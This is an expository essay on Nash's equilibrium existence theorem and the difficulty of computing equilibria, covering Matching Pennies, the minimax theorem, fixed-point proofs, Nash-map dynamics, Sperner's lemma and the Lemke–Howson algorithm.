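# Nash Equilibrium as a Precedent: The Worth of Existence Theorems Whose Solutions Are Hard to Compute

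## Games, equilibria, and the gap between existing and being found

An existence theorem proves that an object with stated properties exists, whether or not it shows how to find it. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose outcomes depend on what other people decide, rests on one. John Nash's *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games* (1950) used a fixed-point theorem to prove that every game with finitely many players and options has an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Half a century later, computer scientists produced strong evidence that no practical method can find such an equilibrium in every game. This raises the question of what an existence theorem is worth if nobody can compute the object it proves to exist.

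In *Elusive equilibria*, a magazine article on the hardness result, Freiberger (2018) wrote that an existence theorem is worth nothing for practical purposes if its solution is too hard to compute, though most mathematicians live happily with such theorems. Constantinos Daskalakis, one of the computer scientists behind the result, told Freiberger that everyone should look for constructive proofs, except people who never aim to obtain the object.

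People who study idealized agents may fall under that exception. An idealized agent is a mathematical model of a reasoner with unlimited memory and computing time, so theorems about such agents concern machines that nobody could build. In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) proved the existence of reflective oracles, which are randomizing devices that answer questions about the output probabilities of programs that can consult the same device. They grant that the perfect reasoner is unrealistic, but defend it as a tractable first approximation to real agents, like those long used in statistics and economics. It is hard to settle in the abstract whether that defence extends to objects nobody can compute. Game theory offers the best-documented case, because economists and computer scientists have argued over Nash's theorem for decades and have exact results to draw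 on.

### Matching Pennies

Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, defined a finite game as a set of players, each with a finite set of actions ("pure strategies") and a payoff function, which assigns that player a number for every combination of actions. Matching Pennies is about the smallest game in which equilibrium needs chance. Two players each lay down a coin at the same moment, heads or tails up. Player 1 wins if the coins match, player 2 if they differ. A win pays 1 and a loss 0, as in the version that Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, use. With player 1's payoff written first, the game looks like this:

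| | Player 2: heads | Player 2: tails |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: heads | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Player 1: tails | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

A best response is a strategy that earns a player the most, given what the others do. If both coins show heads, player 2 gets 0 and would get 1 by switching to tails. But then player 1 would get 0 and would do better by switching to tails too, after which player 2 would prefer heads, player 1 would follow, and both coins would show heads again. In each of the four outcomes, the loser would have won by turning over their own coin, so no pair of fixed choices is stable.

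A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's actions. Let player 1 show heads with probability *p* and player 2 with probability *q*, independently. Player 1's expected payoff is the probability that the coins match, *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*), and player 2's is 1 minus that. Player 1 earns *q* on average by showing heads and 1 − *q* by showing tails. If *q* = 1/2, both actions earn 1/2, so every mixture of them does too, and player 1 can't gain by changing strategy. The same holds for player 2 when *p* = 1/2. Therefore *p* = *q* = 1/2 is a Nash equilibrium, a choice of one strategy per player in which no player can gain by changing only their own.

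This is also the game's only equilibrium. If *q* were above 1/2, player 1's best response would be heads every time, and player 2's best response to that is tails every time, which makes *q* zero. A *q* below 1/2 fails in the same way, and so does any *p* other than 1/2. Newcomers often find this equilibrium odd because neither player has a positive reason to randomize evenly, since playing heads every time would earn the same 1/2. The equilibrium holds because any other mixture would give the opponent something to exploit.

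An ε-Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategies from which no player can gain more than ε by deviating alone. Suppose player 1's habits are slightly off and *p* = 0.6, while *q* stays at 1/2. Player 1 still earns 1/2 whatever happens. Player 2 earns 1/2 and could earn 0.6 by always showing tails, a gain of 0.1, so this is a 0.1-Nash equilibrium. (Some authors want more. Goldberg (2011), in *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria*, forbids players to put any probability on an action that earns over ε less than another. Player 2 here spends half the time on heads, worth 0.4, when tails is worth 0.6, so by that standard ε has to be 0.2.)

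One technical reason for the relaxation is that equilibrium probabilities can be irrational in games with three or more players, even when every payoff is rational. Nash worked out a simplified three-player poker game and found a single equilibrium, in which the first player opens the betting on a high card with probability (21 − √321)/10, about 0.308. No program can print all the decimals of an irrational number, so a computer scientist who asks for "the equilibrium" as output has to settle for an approximation. That approximation is in payoffs and not necessarily in behaviour. Goldberg cites a result of Kousha Etessami and Mihalis Yannakakis that in some three-player games an ε-Nash equilibrium with a minute ε is as far from every exact equilibrium as two sets of probabilities can be.

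### Four ways of being out of reach

The complaint that an existence theorem delivers nothing usable can mean four different things.

The gap between existing and being found may come from the proof. A non-constructive proof establishes that an object exists without producing one. For example, one such proof shows that an irrational number raised to an irrational power can be rational. If √2 to the power √2 is rational, it is an example. If it is irrational, raising it to the power √2 gives 2, which is rational. This proof doesn't show which case holds, but another proof gives an explicit example by showing that √2 to the power log₂ 9 is 3. Non-constructiveness is therefore a defect of a particular proof, and a better proof can remove it.

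By contrast, the solution to an intractable problem is computable, but computing it takes too long. Roughgarden (2009), in *Computing Equilibria*, imagines a company with 150 employees, many of whom do not get along, that must form a committee of fifteen with no two members at odds, or show that none exists. Checking every possible committee would settle the question, but there are about 1.6 × 10²⁰ of them, and at a billion a second the check would take some five thousand years. Computer scientists believe that no general method for such problems is fundamentally faster.

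No program can compute an uncomputable object, however long it runs. The standard example is Alan Turing's halting problem, which is to decide, for any given program, whether it eventually stops or runs forever. If some program H could do this, a programmer could write a program D that runs H on D's own code and does the opposite, looping forever if H outputs "stops" and stopping if H outputs "runs forever". H would give the wrong answer for D, so no such H exists.

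A limit-computable object is one that a program approximates by guesses that converge to the right answer, with no known bound on the error at any stage. The halting problem, uncomputable as it is, belongs here as well. Run the program in question step by step, guess "runs forever" for as long as it keeps running, and change the guess to "stops" if it stops. The guess changes at most once, and from some point on it is right, but nobody watching can tell in general whether that point has passed. Leike and colleagues liken such a procedure to an anytime algorithm, which a user may interrupt at any moment for a preliminary answer: the answer is close to correct if the program ran long enough, and the user does not know how long that is. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, set this apart from a far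 more comfortable condition that they call "estimable", where the user fixes a precision in advance and the program meets it. The irrational probability in Nash's poker game is estimable. The halting problem is not. (Some questions escape even the weaker condition, such as whether a program stops on every possible input.)

Nash equilibria of finite games are like the committee in that exhaustive search can find them, even though Nash's proof was non-constructive. For two players, Roughgarden describes a search that guesses which actions each player uses with positive probability. A player who mixes must earn the same from every action in the mix, and no more from any action outside it. These are linear conditions on the opponent's probabilities, and a computer can quickly solve them or find that they have no solution. The list of guesses is finite, and by Nash's theorem at least one of them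 succeeds. In Matching Pennies, the guess that both players use both actions gives *q* = 1 − *q*, so *q* = 1/2, and likewise *p* = 1/2; the other eight guesses fail. With three or more players, a program can lay a grid over the mixed strategies and test each point. Expected payoffs vary continuously with the probabilities, so a fine enough grid contains a point close to an exact equilibrium at which no player can gain more than ε by changing strategy.

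The difficulty is therefore one of time. With enough hardware and time, we could find an equilibrium of any finite game to within any chosen ε, whereas no amount of hardware would solve the halting problem. If each of two players has *m* actions, there are (2ᵐ − 1)² guesses to try, which is about a million for ten actions and about 10³⁰ for fifty. By 1951 Nash had noted that the work grows rather rapidly with the complexity of the game, and that games much more complex than three-handed toy poker might need approximate computation.

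### Polynomial time, reductions and the worst case

Computer scientists measure running time by the number of basic steps an algorithm takes, as a function of the length *n* of its input. For a two-player game, the input is the payoff table. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if, for some constants *c* and *k*, it finishes within *c* × *n*ᵏ steps on every input of length *n*. A problem is intractable if it is computable but has no such algorithm.

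Roughgarden illustrates the divide by comparing 100*n*² with *n*! (the product of the whole numbers up to *n*). At *n* = 2 the polynomial is larger, 400 against 2. At *n* = 10 it is 10,000 against 3.6 million, and at *n* = 25 it is 62,500 against more than 10²⁵. Faster machines help the slow algorithm very little. Doubling a computer's speed lets an *n*² algorithm handle inputs about 1.4 times as long in the same time, but it takes a 2ⁿ algorithm only from inputs of length 50, say, to length 51.

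A problem can have a huge number of candidate solutions and still be tractable. For example, 1,000 new doctors and 1,000 hospitals, each ranking the other side, can be paired in 1,000! ways, more than the number of atoms in the known universe. A matching is stable if no doctor and hospital would both prefer each other to their assigned partners. An algorithm that David Gale and Lloyd Shapley analysed finds a stable matching in a number of steps proportional to *n*², where *n* is the number of doctors, and the algorithm also serves as a proof that one always exists. Existence theorems are most useful when they come with an efficient algorithm like this, so it is reasonable to ask why Nash's theorem should not have one too.

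The polynomial cutoff is crude, since an algorithm that needs *n*¹⁰⁰ steps meets it but is useless in practice. Roughgarden defends the definition mainly from experience: problems with polynomial-time algorithms have almost always turned out to have fast practical ones, and problems that seem to have no polynomial-time algorithm have nearly always taken great effort to solve, even at moderate sizes.

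Computer scientists can rarely prove outright that a problem is intractable, so they compare problems with one another. A reduction from problem A to problem B consists of two polynomial-time procedures, one that turns any instance of A into an instance of B, and one that turns a solution of the B instance back into a solution of the original. A fast algorithm for B therefore gives a fast algorithm for A, so B is at least as hard as A. Goldberg gives an example of a reduction showing that finding an equilibrium is no easier in symmetric games, where both players face the same actions and payoffs, than in two-player games in general. The reduction takes any two-player game, adds a constant to make all payoffs positive, and builds a symmetric game in which each player chooses a role (row player or column player) and an action for that role. If the players choose different roles, they receive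 the shifted payoffs, and if they choose the same role, they both get nothing. In any equilibrium of the new game, the players take opposite roles with positive probability, and their probabilities within those roles, rescaled to sum to 1, form an equilibrium of the original game.

A problem is hard for a class of problems if every problem in the class reduces to it. The committee problem, in its general form, is hard for NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. A fast algorithm for choosing committees would therefore give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP, which most computer scientists doubt exists. Showing that equilibria are hard to find required a smaller class, PPAD, because equilibria, unlike harmonious committees, always exist.

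Hardness in this sense concerns the worst case. If a problem is NP-hard, and some problems in NP have no polynomial-time algorithm, then no algorithm solves it quickly on every input. This leaves open how common the slow inputs are and whether they arise in practice. Matching Pennies belongs to an easy family of games. Subtracting 1/2 from every payoff makes it zero-sum, meaning one player's gain is the other's loss, and linear programming, a standard optimization method, finds an equilibrium of any two-player zero-sum game in polynomial time. Roughgarden accepts the objection that running time matters only on inputs people care about, but doubts that studying randomly generated games is a good reply, because under the usual definitions a random game has the structure of an interesting one with probability zero. He prefers to define the kinds of games that arise in applications and prove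 whether each kind is easy or hard.

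## 1928 to 1954: existence proved by fixed-point theorems

In 1928, the mathematician John von Neumann proved game theory's first general existence theorem, which showed that every finite two-player zero-sum game has a solution. Nash extended the result to all finite games two decades later. Mathematicians eventually found a fast way to compute von Neumann's solutions, but nobody has found one for Nash's.

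### The minimax theorem

Write *x* for player 1's mixed strategy, *y* for player 2's, and *A* for the table of player 1's payoffs. Player 1's expected payoff is *x*ᵀ*Ay*, the average of the table's entries weighted by their probabilities. Two numbers then matter:

- *v*₁ = max over *x* of (min over *y* of *x*ᵀ*Ay*), the most that player 1 can guarantee whatever player 2 does
- *v*₂ = min over *y* of (max over *x* of *x*ᵀ*Ay*), the lowest payoff to which player 2 can hold player 1

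*v*₁ can't exceed *v*₂, since nobody can hold player 1 below an amount that player 1 can guarantee. Von Neumann's minimax theorem shows that the two are equal when both players can use mixed strategies. In Matching Pennies without randomizing, player 1 can guarantee only 0 and player 2 can hold player 1 only to 1, but if both may randomize, *v*₁ = *v*₂ = 1/2.

Daskalakis's lecture slides, *Computational Complexity in Games and Auctions*, work through an election game to show how to compute such a solution. Each candidate picks a theme, and the payoffs are candidate 1's gains and candidate 2's losses.

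| | Candidate 2: morality | Candidate 2: tax cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate 1: economy | 3 | −1 |
| Candidate 1: society | −2 | 1 |

If candidate 1 announces an even mixture, candidate 2 replies with tax cuts, and candidate 1 gets 0. To do better, candidate 1 chooses the probabilities *x*₁ and *x*₂ that maximize the guaranteed payoff *z*, where 3*x*₁ − 2*x*₂ ≥ *z* (the payoff against morality) and −*x*₁ + *x*₂ ≥ *z* (the payoff against tax cuts). This is a linear program, a problem of maximizing a linear quantity under linear constraints. Its solution is *x* = (3/7, 4/7), with *z* = 1/7. Candidate 2 solves a similar program and finds *y* = (2/7, 5/7), which limits the loss to 1/7.

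Each candidate found a strategy without knowing the other's, yet the pair is a Nash equilibrium. Candidate 1 gets at least 1/7 by playing *x* and can't get more than 1/7 against *y*, so neither candidate gains by deviating. The two amounts agree because the candidates' linear programs are duals, which means their best values are equal. The same method works for every two-player zero-sum game. George Dantzig and others developed linear programming in the 1940s, and in 1979, 51 years after the existence theorem, Leonid Khachiyan proved that linear programs can be solved in polynomial time.

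Von Neumann also explained why a payoff table can represent a long game such as poker. A strategy is a complete plan that specifies a move for every situation that could arise, so the players can choose their strategies before the first card is dealt. The table may be enormous, since a player with two possible moves in each of thirty situations has about a billion plans. But the minimax theorem did not carry over to other games. Myerson (1999), in *Nash Equilibrium and the History of Economic Theory*, attributes this to the way von Neumann stated it, as an equality between what the two players can guarantee. Outside zero-sum games, a player may have no interest in minimizing the other's payoff, and the guarantees need not be equal. For games with more players, von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern studied coalitions instead.

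### Brouwer's and Kakutani's theorems

Nash proved the general case using a theorem in topology that the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer had proved around 1910. Let *D* be a region of ordinary *n*-dimensional space that is compact (it includes its boundary and does not extend to infinity) and convex (it contains the straight line between any two of its points). Then every continuous function *f* from *D* to itself has a point *x* in *D* where *f*(*x*) = *x*.

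In one dimension, where *D* is the interval from 0 to 1, the proof is short. *f*(*x*) − *x* is zero or positive at 0 and zero or negative at 1, and it varies continuously, so it is zero somewhere in the interval. We can also find the fixed point by checking the sign at the midpoint, keeping the half in which the sign changes, and repeating. In two or more dimensions, *f*(*x*) − *x* has no single sign to check, and Brouwer's theorem does not give another way to find the point.

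All the conditions are necessary. Rotating a flat ring by a quarter turn moves every point, but a ring is not convex because it has a hole. Adding 1 to every number moves every point of the line, but the line is unbounded. Halving every number between 0 and 1 leaves only 0 in place, so no point stays fixed if the interval excludes its endpoints.

In 1941 Shizuo Kakutani extended the theorem to rules *F* that assign to each point *x* in *D* a subset *F*(*x*) of *D*. If every *F*(*x*) is non-empty and convex, and *F* has a closed graph, then some *x* belongs to *F*(*x*). A closed graph means that if points *x*₁, *x*₂, … approach *x*, and points *y*₁, *y*₂, …, with each *y*ₙ in *F*(*x*ₙ), approach *y*, then *y* belongs to *F*(*x*).

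To see what convexity does, let *F*(*x*) contain only 1 when *x* is below 1/2 and only 0 when *x* is above 1/2. The closed graph forces both 0 and 1 into the set at 1/2. If the set contained nothing else, there would be no fixed point. Convexity adds everything between 0 and 1, including 1/2 itself, which is therefore a fixed point. According to Myerson, Kakutani was generalizing two techniques that von Neumann had used, one in the 1928 paper and the other in a 1937 model of economic growth. (An infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem later served to prove that reflective oracles exist.)

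### The 1950 proof: best responses

Nash's 1950 proof is less than a page long. Let a point *s* consist of one mixed strategy for each player. The set of all such points is compact and convex. In Matching Pennies, it is the square of pairs (*p*, *q*), where *p* and *q* are the two players' probabilities of showing heads. Nash wrote that a point *t* "counters" *s* if each player's strategy in *t* is a best response to the other players' strategies in *s*. Let *B*(*s*) be the set of points that counter *s*. If *s* belongs to *B*(*s*), then each player's strategy in *s* is a best response to the others' strategies, which is the definition of an equilibrium.

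*B* meets Kakutani's conditions. *B*(*s*) is non-empty because each player has finitely many actions, at least one of which earns the most. It is convex because a player's expected payoff is linear in that player's own probabilities, so any mixture of two strategies that earn the maximum also earns it. The graph is closed because payoffs vary continuously, so if no deviation is profitable at any stage of a converging sequence, none is profitable in the limit. Kakutani's theorem then gives a self-countering point. Nash credited the mathematician David Gale with the idea of using the theorem.

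In Matching Pennies, every point with *q* = 0 counters the point (0.8, 0.5), because player 1 does equally well with any *p* and player 2 does best with tails. Best responses jump from one extreme to the other at 1/2, so they do not form a continuous function, and this proof therefore needs Kakutani's theorem rather than Brouwer's.

Nash observed that for two-player zero-sum games, the existence of an equilibrium is equivalent to the minimax theorem, and all equilibria give the players the same expected payoffs. Neither player therefore needs to worry about which equilibrium the other has in mind, but in general players do. One example in the 1951 paper has two players with two actions each. They get 1 and 2 respectively if both choose their first action, and 2 and 1 if both choose their second. Otherwise one loses 1 and the other loses 4, depending on who chose which action. Both outcomes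 with matching choices are equilibria, and in a third equilibrium the players randomize and each loses 1/4 on average. A fixed-point theorem guarantees at least one equilibrium but gives no reason to expect any particular one, though Nash added that empirical tests showed a tendency toward the one where both players choose their first action.

### The 1951 proof: shifting weight toward better actions

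Nash's second proof builds a continuous function, so that Brouwer's theorem is enough. Start from any choice of mixed strategies. For a given player, let *c*ₐ be the current probability of action *a*. Let *g*ₐ be the gain from *a*: the amount by which always playing *a* would beat the player's current expected payoff, or 0 if it would not. The map changes each probability to

*c*ₐ′ = (*c*ₐ + *g*ₐ) / (1 + *G*), where *G* is the sum of the player's gains over all actions.

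The map changes every player's probabilities at once in this way. Actions that do better than the current mixture receive extra weight, and dividing by 1 + *G* makes the probabilities sum to 1 again. The map is continuous because payoffs are continuous, so by Brouwer's theorem it has a fixed point.

The fixed points are exactly the equilibria. At an equilibrium, no action beats the player's current payoff, so all the gains are 0 and the map changes nothing. Conversely, suppose the map leaves a point where it is. A player's current payoff is an average over the actions the player uses, so at least one of those actions earns no more than the average. Its gain is 0, so the map sends its probability *c*ₐ to *c*ₐ / (1 + *G*). This probability is positive and has not changed, so *G* must be 0, which means no action has a positive gain. Since this holds for every player, nobody can profit by deviating.

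Nash called this proof "a considerable improvement" on the first. The historian Giocoli (2004), in *Nash Equilibrium*, finds the comment puzzling because Kakutani's theorem is more general than Brouwer's. Brouwer's theorem was better known at the time, which may partly explain the comment. Nash also used the explicit map to prove that every finite game has an equilibrium that respects all of the game's symmetries. The map treats interchangeable players and actions alike, so it sends symmetric points to symmetric points, and applying Brouwer's theorem to those points alone gives the result.

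Both arguments are widely accepted. *GameTheory (Lean 4)*, a library of proofs for the Lean proof checker, includes a machine-checked proof of Nash's theorem that uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. The library's documentation lists computing equilibria as a non-goal. A computer can thus verify every step of the existence proof without getting any closer to finding an equilibrium of a particular game.

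### Repeating the map

An obvious way to look for an equilibrium is to start with some strategies and apply the map repeatedly until they settle. Take Matching Pennies with *p* = 0.8 and *q* = 0.5. Player 1 earns 0.5 from either action, so both gains are 0 and *p* stays at 0.8. Player 2, who wins on a mismatch, earns 0.2 from heads and 0.8 from tails, for an average of 0.5, so tails has a gain of 0.3 and heads has none. Player 2's probability of heads therefore falls to 0.5/1.3, about 0.385, and that of tails rises to 0.8/1.3, about 0.615.

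Now player 1 has a reason to change, since player 2 shows tails more often than heads. Continuing the calculation gives these values:

| Step | *p* | *q* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.385 |
| 2 | 0.675 | 0.313 |
| 4 | 0.436 | 0.276 |
| 7 | 0.313 | 0.530 |
| 10 | 0.502 | 0.665 |
| 13 | 0.652 | 0.526 |

By step 4, *p* has overshot 1/2. Player 2 then starts moving back toward heads and also overshoots, and after thirteen or fourteen steps the pair has circled the equilibrium once. The next circuit runs roughly 0.15 away from the equilibrium.

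Taking more steps doesn't help reach the equilibrium. Let *u* = *p* − 1/2 and *v* = *q* − 1/2 be the distances from equilibrium. When both are small, one step takes (*u*, *v*) to approximately (*u* + *v*/2, *v* − *u*/2). This multiplies *u*² + *v*² by about 5/4, so the distance from equilibrium increases by about 12 percent, and a point that starts very close to (1/2, 1/2) spirals outward. Brouwer's theorem guarantees only that some point stays fixed, however the map moves the others.

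*Dynamics of the Nash Map* (Becker, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2007) showed that two-player games with two actions per player fall into three types under the Nash map, represented by the Prisoner's Dilemma, Matching Pennies and Chicken. In the first type, some strategy is best whatever the opponent does, and the dynamics are trivial (Kitchens, *The dynamics of 2 by 2 games*, 2008). In Matching Pennies, if a loss costs 1 instead of paying 0, all gains double, and repeating the map leads to a cycle of eight points (Hofbauer, *Game Dynamics*, crediting Becker and colleagues).

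Smaller steps help in this game. If we multiply every gain by a small number *h*, the strategies end up circling on a curve whose size shrinks in proportion to *h*. In the limit of infinitely small steps, the map becomes a differential equation whose solutions approach the equilibrium of Matching Pennies. Hofbauer traces this equation to a 1950 paper by George Brown and von Neumann. But Matching Pennies is a zero-sum game, and linear programming already solves those efficiently. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022) proved in *Nash, Conley, and Computation* that in some games, every continuous rule of this kind, which moves players using only their current strategies and no randomness, fails to reach equilibrium from some starting points.

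### From games to markets

The first important use of Nash's theorem was in the theory of markets. In 1874 the economist Léon Walras described an economy as a system of equations in which prices make supply equal demand for every good at once. Economists worked with this model for eighty years without a general proof that such prices exist. Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu published one in 1954, and Lionel McKenzie published another that year. Myerson writes that Nash's theorem directly inspired the early proofs.

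Arrow and Debreu modeled the economy as a game. Consumers choose what to buy, firms choose what to produce, and a fictitious player sets the prices. This player's payoff is the value, at those prices, of demand minus supply. The payoff is never above zero, because consumers can't spend more than they have. If demand for some good exceeded supply, the price-setter could put all the weight on that good's price and get a positive payoff, so no good is in excess demand at an equilibrium. A consumer's options depend on the prices, which another player chooses, whereas in Nash's games everyone's options are fixed. Debreu had already extended the existence theorem to such cases in 1952. The proof also needs assumptions about tastes and technology, including convexity, which Kakutani's theorem requires.

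Walras's description might have been inconsistent, in which case economists' conclusions from it would have applied to no possible economy. Arrow and Debreu's existence proof ruled this out for economies that meet its assumptions, and they did not need to compute any prices to do so. The proof left open whether any real market reaches equilibrium prices, which economists went on to argue about separately.

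Nash equilibrium caught on much more slowly as an account of how people behave in games. Giocoli reports a count of only 63 citations of Nash's 1950 paper between 1966 and 1983, and says economists barely noticed the concept for nearly three decades, except as a mathematical tool like the one Arrow and Debreu used. It entered the standard textbooks around 1990. Nash shared the 1994 Nobel prize in economics with John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who had extended the theory to players with private information and to games that unfold over time.

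By the fiftieth anniversary of the first paper, Myerson had described its effect on the social sciences as "comparable to that of the discovery of the DNA double helix" in biology. Before Nash, economists' one general method was the theory of prices, which was of little use for studying bargaining, the inside of a firm, or corruption. Equilibrium analysis gave them a common way to study incentives in any institution. Nash had also suggested extending the theory to cooperation by treating each step of a negotiation as a move in a larger game.

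Myerson defends the concept without assuming that people are really so rational. Suppose an economist predicts that people will do badly under some institution, and the prediction is not an equilibrium. Then at least one person could do better by choosing more wisely, so the trouble may lie with that person's education rather than with the institution. To argue convincingly for reform, the economist should show that things go wrong even when everyone responds well to everyone else. The existence of an equilibrium in every finite game matters a great deal here, because without it the method would sometimes have nothing to analyse. Being able to solve every game matters less, because Myerson hoped for a canon of some dozens of models that students could work through, and such models are usually small.

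### What people asked about computation

Interest in calculating equilibria was strong, and some of it was much older than the existence proofs. Daskalakis's slides show a hydraulic apparatus that the economist Irving Fisher designed in 1891 to find the equilibrium of an economy with three people and three goods. For zero-sum games, Brown proposed in 1951 that each player repeatedly give a best response to the opponent's past average behaviour. Julia Robinson proved that the averages converge to a solution, in an article that directly follows Nash's in the same issue of the *Annals of Mathematics*.

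Nash's article gives some advice on finding equilibria by hand. One method is to strike out any strategy that another strategy beats whatever the opponents do, then look for strategies of the other players that have become inferior as a result. Another is to suppose that an equilibrium lies in some region and derive a contradiction. Both methods depend on luck or ingenuity, but in the three-player poker game they eliminated most of the betting probabilities, leaving a small system of equations that Nash and Lloyd Shapley could solve.

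Economists had a different question, which was how people come to play an equilibrium. Giocoli calls this the "how and why" of equilibrium. Nash had offered an answer in his doctoral thesis. It describes a large population for each role in the game, whose members meet at random, play many rounds, and learn from experience which actions pay best. If the frequencies of the actions are stable, and people use only the actions that pay best, those frequencies form an equilibrium. Nobody needs to know the rules or reason about anyone else. But the argument assumes stability, and the circling in Matching Pennies shows that simple adjustment need not produce it. Nash left the population argument out of the 1951 article, so most economists saw only the fixed-point argument. When Martin Shubik used the concept to analyse competition between firms in 1959, he conceded that the definition of equilibrium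 "does not explain how or why the individuals move to this point".

Nobody seems to have asked how fast the computation needed to find an equilibrium must grow with the size of the game. There was no standard way to ask this, since computer scientists began to define efficient algorithms as those that run in polynomial time only in the mid-1960s, and the theory of NP-complete problems dates from 1971. In the meantime, mathematicians began looking for general algorithms, including some that find an equilibrium by following a path.

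## 1964 to 1994: algorithms that follow the proof, and the class PPAD

In 1964 Carlton Lemke and Joseph Howson published an algorithm that finds an equilibrium of any two-player game. Three years later the economist Herbert Scarf published an algorithm that finds approximate fixed points of continuous functions, which can be used to find approximate equilibria of games with any number of players. Both algorithms follow a path from a known starting point, and the argument that the path must end at a solution also proves that a solution exists. But the paths can be extremely long. Computer scientists later used this kind of path to define how hard the problem is.

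### Sperner's lemma

Scarf's approach is easiest to understand through a lemma about colouring that Emanuel Sperner proved in 1928. A large triangle has one red, one yellow and one blue corner, and is cut into small triangles that meet edge to edge. The remaining corners of the small triangles can each be any of the three colours, except that a corner on a side of the large triangle must have one of the two colours at the ends of that side. The lemma states that at least one small triangle has corners of all three colours.

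In a lecture, Daskalakis explains the proof by treating the large triangle as a factory and each small triangle as a room. An edge with one red end and one yellow end is a door, and every other edge is a wall. Two sides of the factory have no doors to the outside, because one has no red points and the other has no yellow ones. The third side, between the red and yellow corners, may have several. Goldberg reduces them to one by adding a fan of extra rooms along that side. Each extra room joins the yellow corner to two neighbouring points on the side. The outer edge of the fan runs from the yellow corner to the red corner, so it is the only door to the outside.

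That door takes you into a room with a red corner and a yellow corner. If the third corner is blue, the search is over. If it is red or yellow, the room has exactly one other door, so you go through it and repeat. You can't leave the factory without first returning to the room where you started, and you can't return to any room, because the first room you visited twice would need a third door besides the two you had already used, and no room has three. Since the number of rooms is finite, the walk must stop, and it can stop only in a room with all three colours. This room isn't part of the fan, where every corner is red or yellow.

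The same argument shows that the number of three-coloured rooms is odd. Each has exactly one door. A walk that starts in a three-coloured room other than the one already found must end in yet another, so the remaining three-coloured rooms come in pairs.

### From colours to fixed points

Let *f* be a continuous function from the triangle to itself. Each point *x* has three weights, *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃, which are at least 0 and sum to 1, so the corners are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). A point *x* can get the colour *i* if *xᵢ* is positive and *f* does not increase *xᵢ*. At least one weight qualifies, because *f* can't increase all the positive weights while the total stays at 1. If several qualify, any of them can set the colour. Each corner gets its own colour, and a point on a side never gets the colour of the opposite corner, because its weight for that corner is zero. The colouring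 therefore meets Sperner's conditions, and some small triangle has all three colours.

At one corner of this small triangle *f* does not increase the first weight, at another the second, and at the remaining corner the third. Suppose the triangle is so small that each weight of *x* and of *f*(*x*) varies by at most δ within it. Then *f* can't increase any weight by more than 2δ anywhere in the triangle. Since the weights sum to 1, it can't reduce any weight by more than 4δ. Every point in the triangle is therefore an approximate fixed point, meaning that *f* hardly moves it.

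Repeating this with smaller and smaller triangles gives a sequence of approximate fixed points, some of which converge to an exact one. This proves Brouwer's theorem for the triangle, and a version of Sperner's lemma with *n* + 1 colours proves it in *n* dimensions. The final step is not an algorithm, because it does not show which of the approximate points converge, and a computer has to stop at some δ.

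To find equilibria, we can take *f* to be the map in Nash's 1951 proof, whose fixed points are the equilibria. For a penalty-kick version of Matching Pennies, Daskalakis colours the square of strategy pairs by the direction in which the players want to move, and all the colours meet at the equilibrium in the centre. Repeating Nash's map makes the strategies spiral away from this point, but a walk through the rooms reaches it, because each step goes into the next room rather than to where the map sends the current point.

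The walk may be very long. Halving the sides of the small triangles quadruples their number, so locating a point to *n* binary digits requires about 4ⁿ rooms. The proof does not rule out a walk through a large fraction of them. Even so, Roughgarden credits Scarf with starting the work on computing market equilibria, whose existence Arrow and Debreu had proved in 1954.

### The Lemke–Howson algorithm

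With only two players, a path can lead to an exact equilibrium. *Finding Nash Equilibria of Two-Player Games* (von Stengel, 2021) gives an example in which player 1 chooses a row and player 2 chooses a column. The columns are numbered 4 and 5 so that every action has its own number.

| | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 3, 3 | 3, 2 |
| Row 2 | 2, 2 | 5, 4 |
| Row 3 | 0, 3 | 6, 0 |

A pair of strategies is an equilibrium exactly when every action is either unused or a best response. The algorithm starts from an artificial point at which nobody plays anything. All five actions are unused there, so the condition holds, although the point is not a pair of strategies. The algorithm then exempts one action from the condition. If the exempt action is row 2, it proceeds as follows:

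1. Player 1 plays row 2. Column 5 is now a best response, since it earns player 2 4 and column 4 earns 2. Column 5 meets the condition in both ways, so it no longer has to stay unused.
2. Player 2 plays column 5. Row 3 now earns player 1 the most, 6, so it no longer has to stay unused.
3. Player 1 shifts probability from row 2 to row 3 until column 4 is as good for player 2 as column 5. This happens when player 1's probabilities are (0, 3/5, 2/5) and both columns earn 12/5.
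4. Player 2 shifts probability from column 5 to column 4 until row 2 is as good for player 1 as row 3. This happens at (1/3, 2/3), where both rows earn 4 and row 1 earns 3.

Row 2 is now a best response and no longer needs its exemption, so the players have reached an equilibrium.

The path works like the walk through the factory. At each intermediate stop, exactly one action is both unused and a best response. The algorithm can relax either of these two properties, and one choice undoes the previous step while the other continues the path. There are finitely many stops and no way to join the path in the middle, so it never repeats a stop. It can't end at the artificial point, which has only one exit for a given exempt action. It must therefore end at a real equilibrium. (This assumes that the game has no coincidental ties between actions, but a tie-breaking rule extends the method to games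 that do.)

This argument proves Nash's theorem for two-player games without topology. It also shows that a game without coincidental ties has an odd number of equilibria, because each path has two ends and every end except the artificial point is an equilibrium. Von Stengel's example has three equilibria. In one of the other two, the players choose row 1 and column 4. In the last, player 1 mixes rows 1 and 2.

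### Games with exponentially long paths

The Lemke–Howson algorithm is often quick, but *Hard-to-Solve Bimatrix Games* (Savani and von Stengel, 2006) constructs games in which it is slow whichever action it exempts at the start. Both players have the same even number of actions, *d*, and the only equilibrium uses all of them. The path lengths are built from Fibonacci numbers. The longest path grows in proportion to about 2.06ᵈ and the shortest in proportion to about 1.43ᵈ. When *d* is 6, the longest takes 88 steps and the shortest 16. When *d* is 100, even the shortest takes about 10¹⁶ steps by the paper's formulas.

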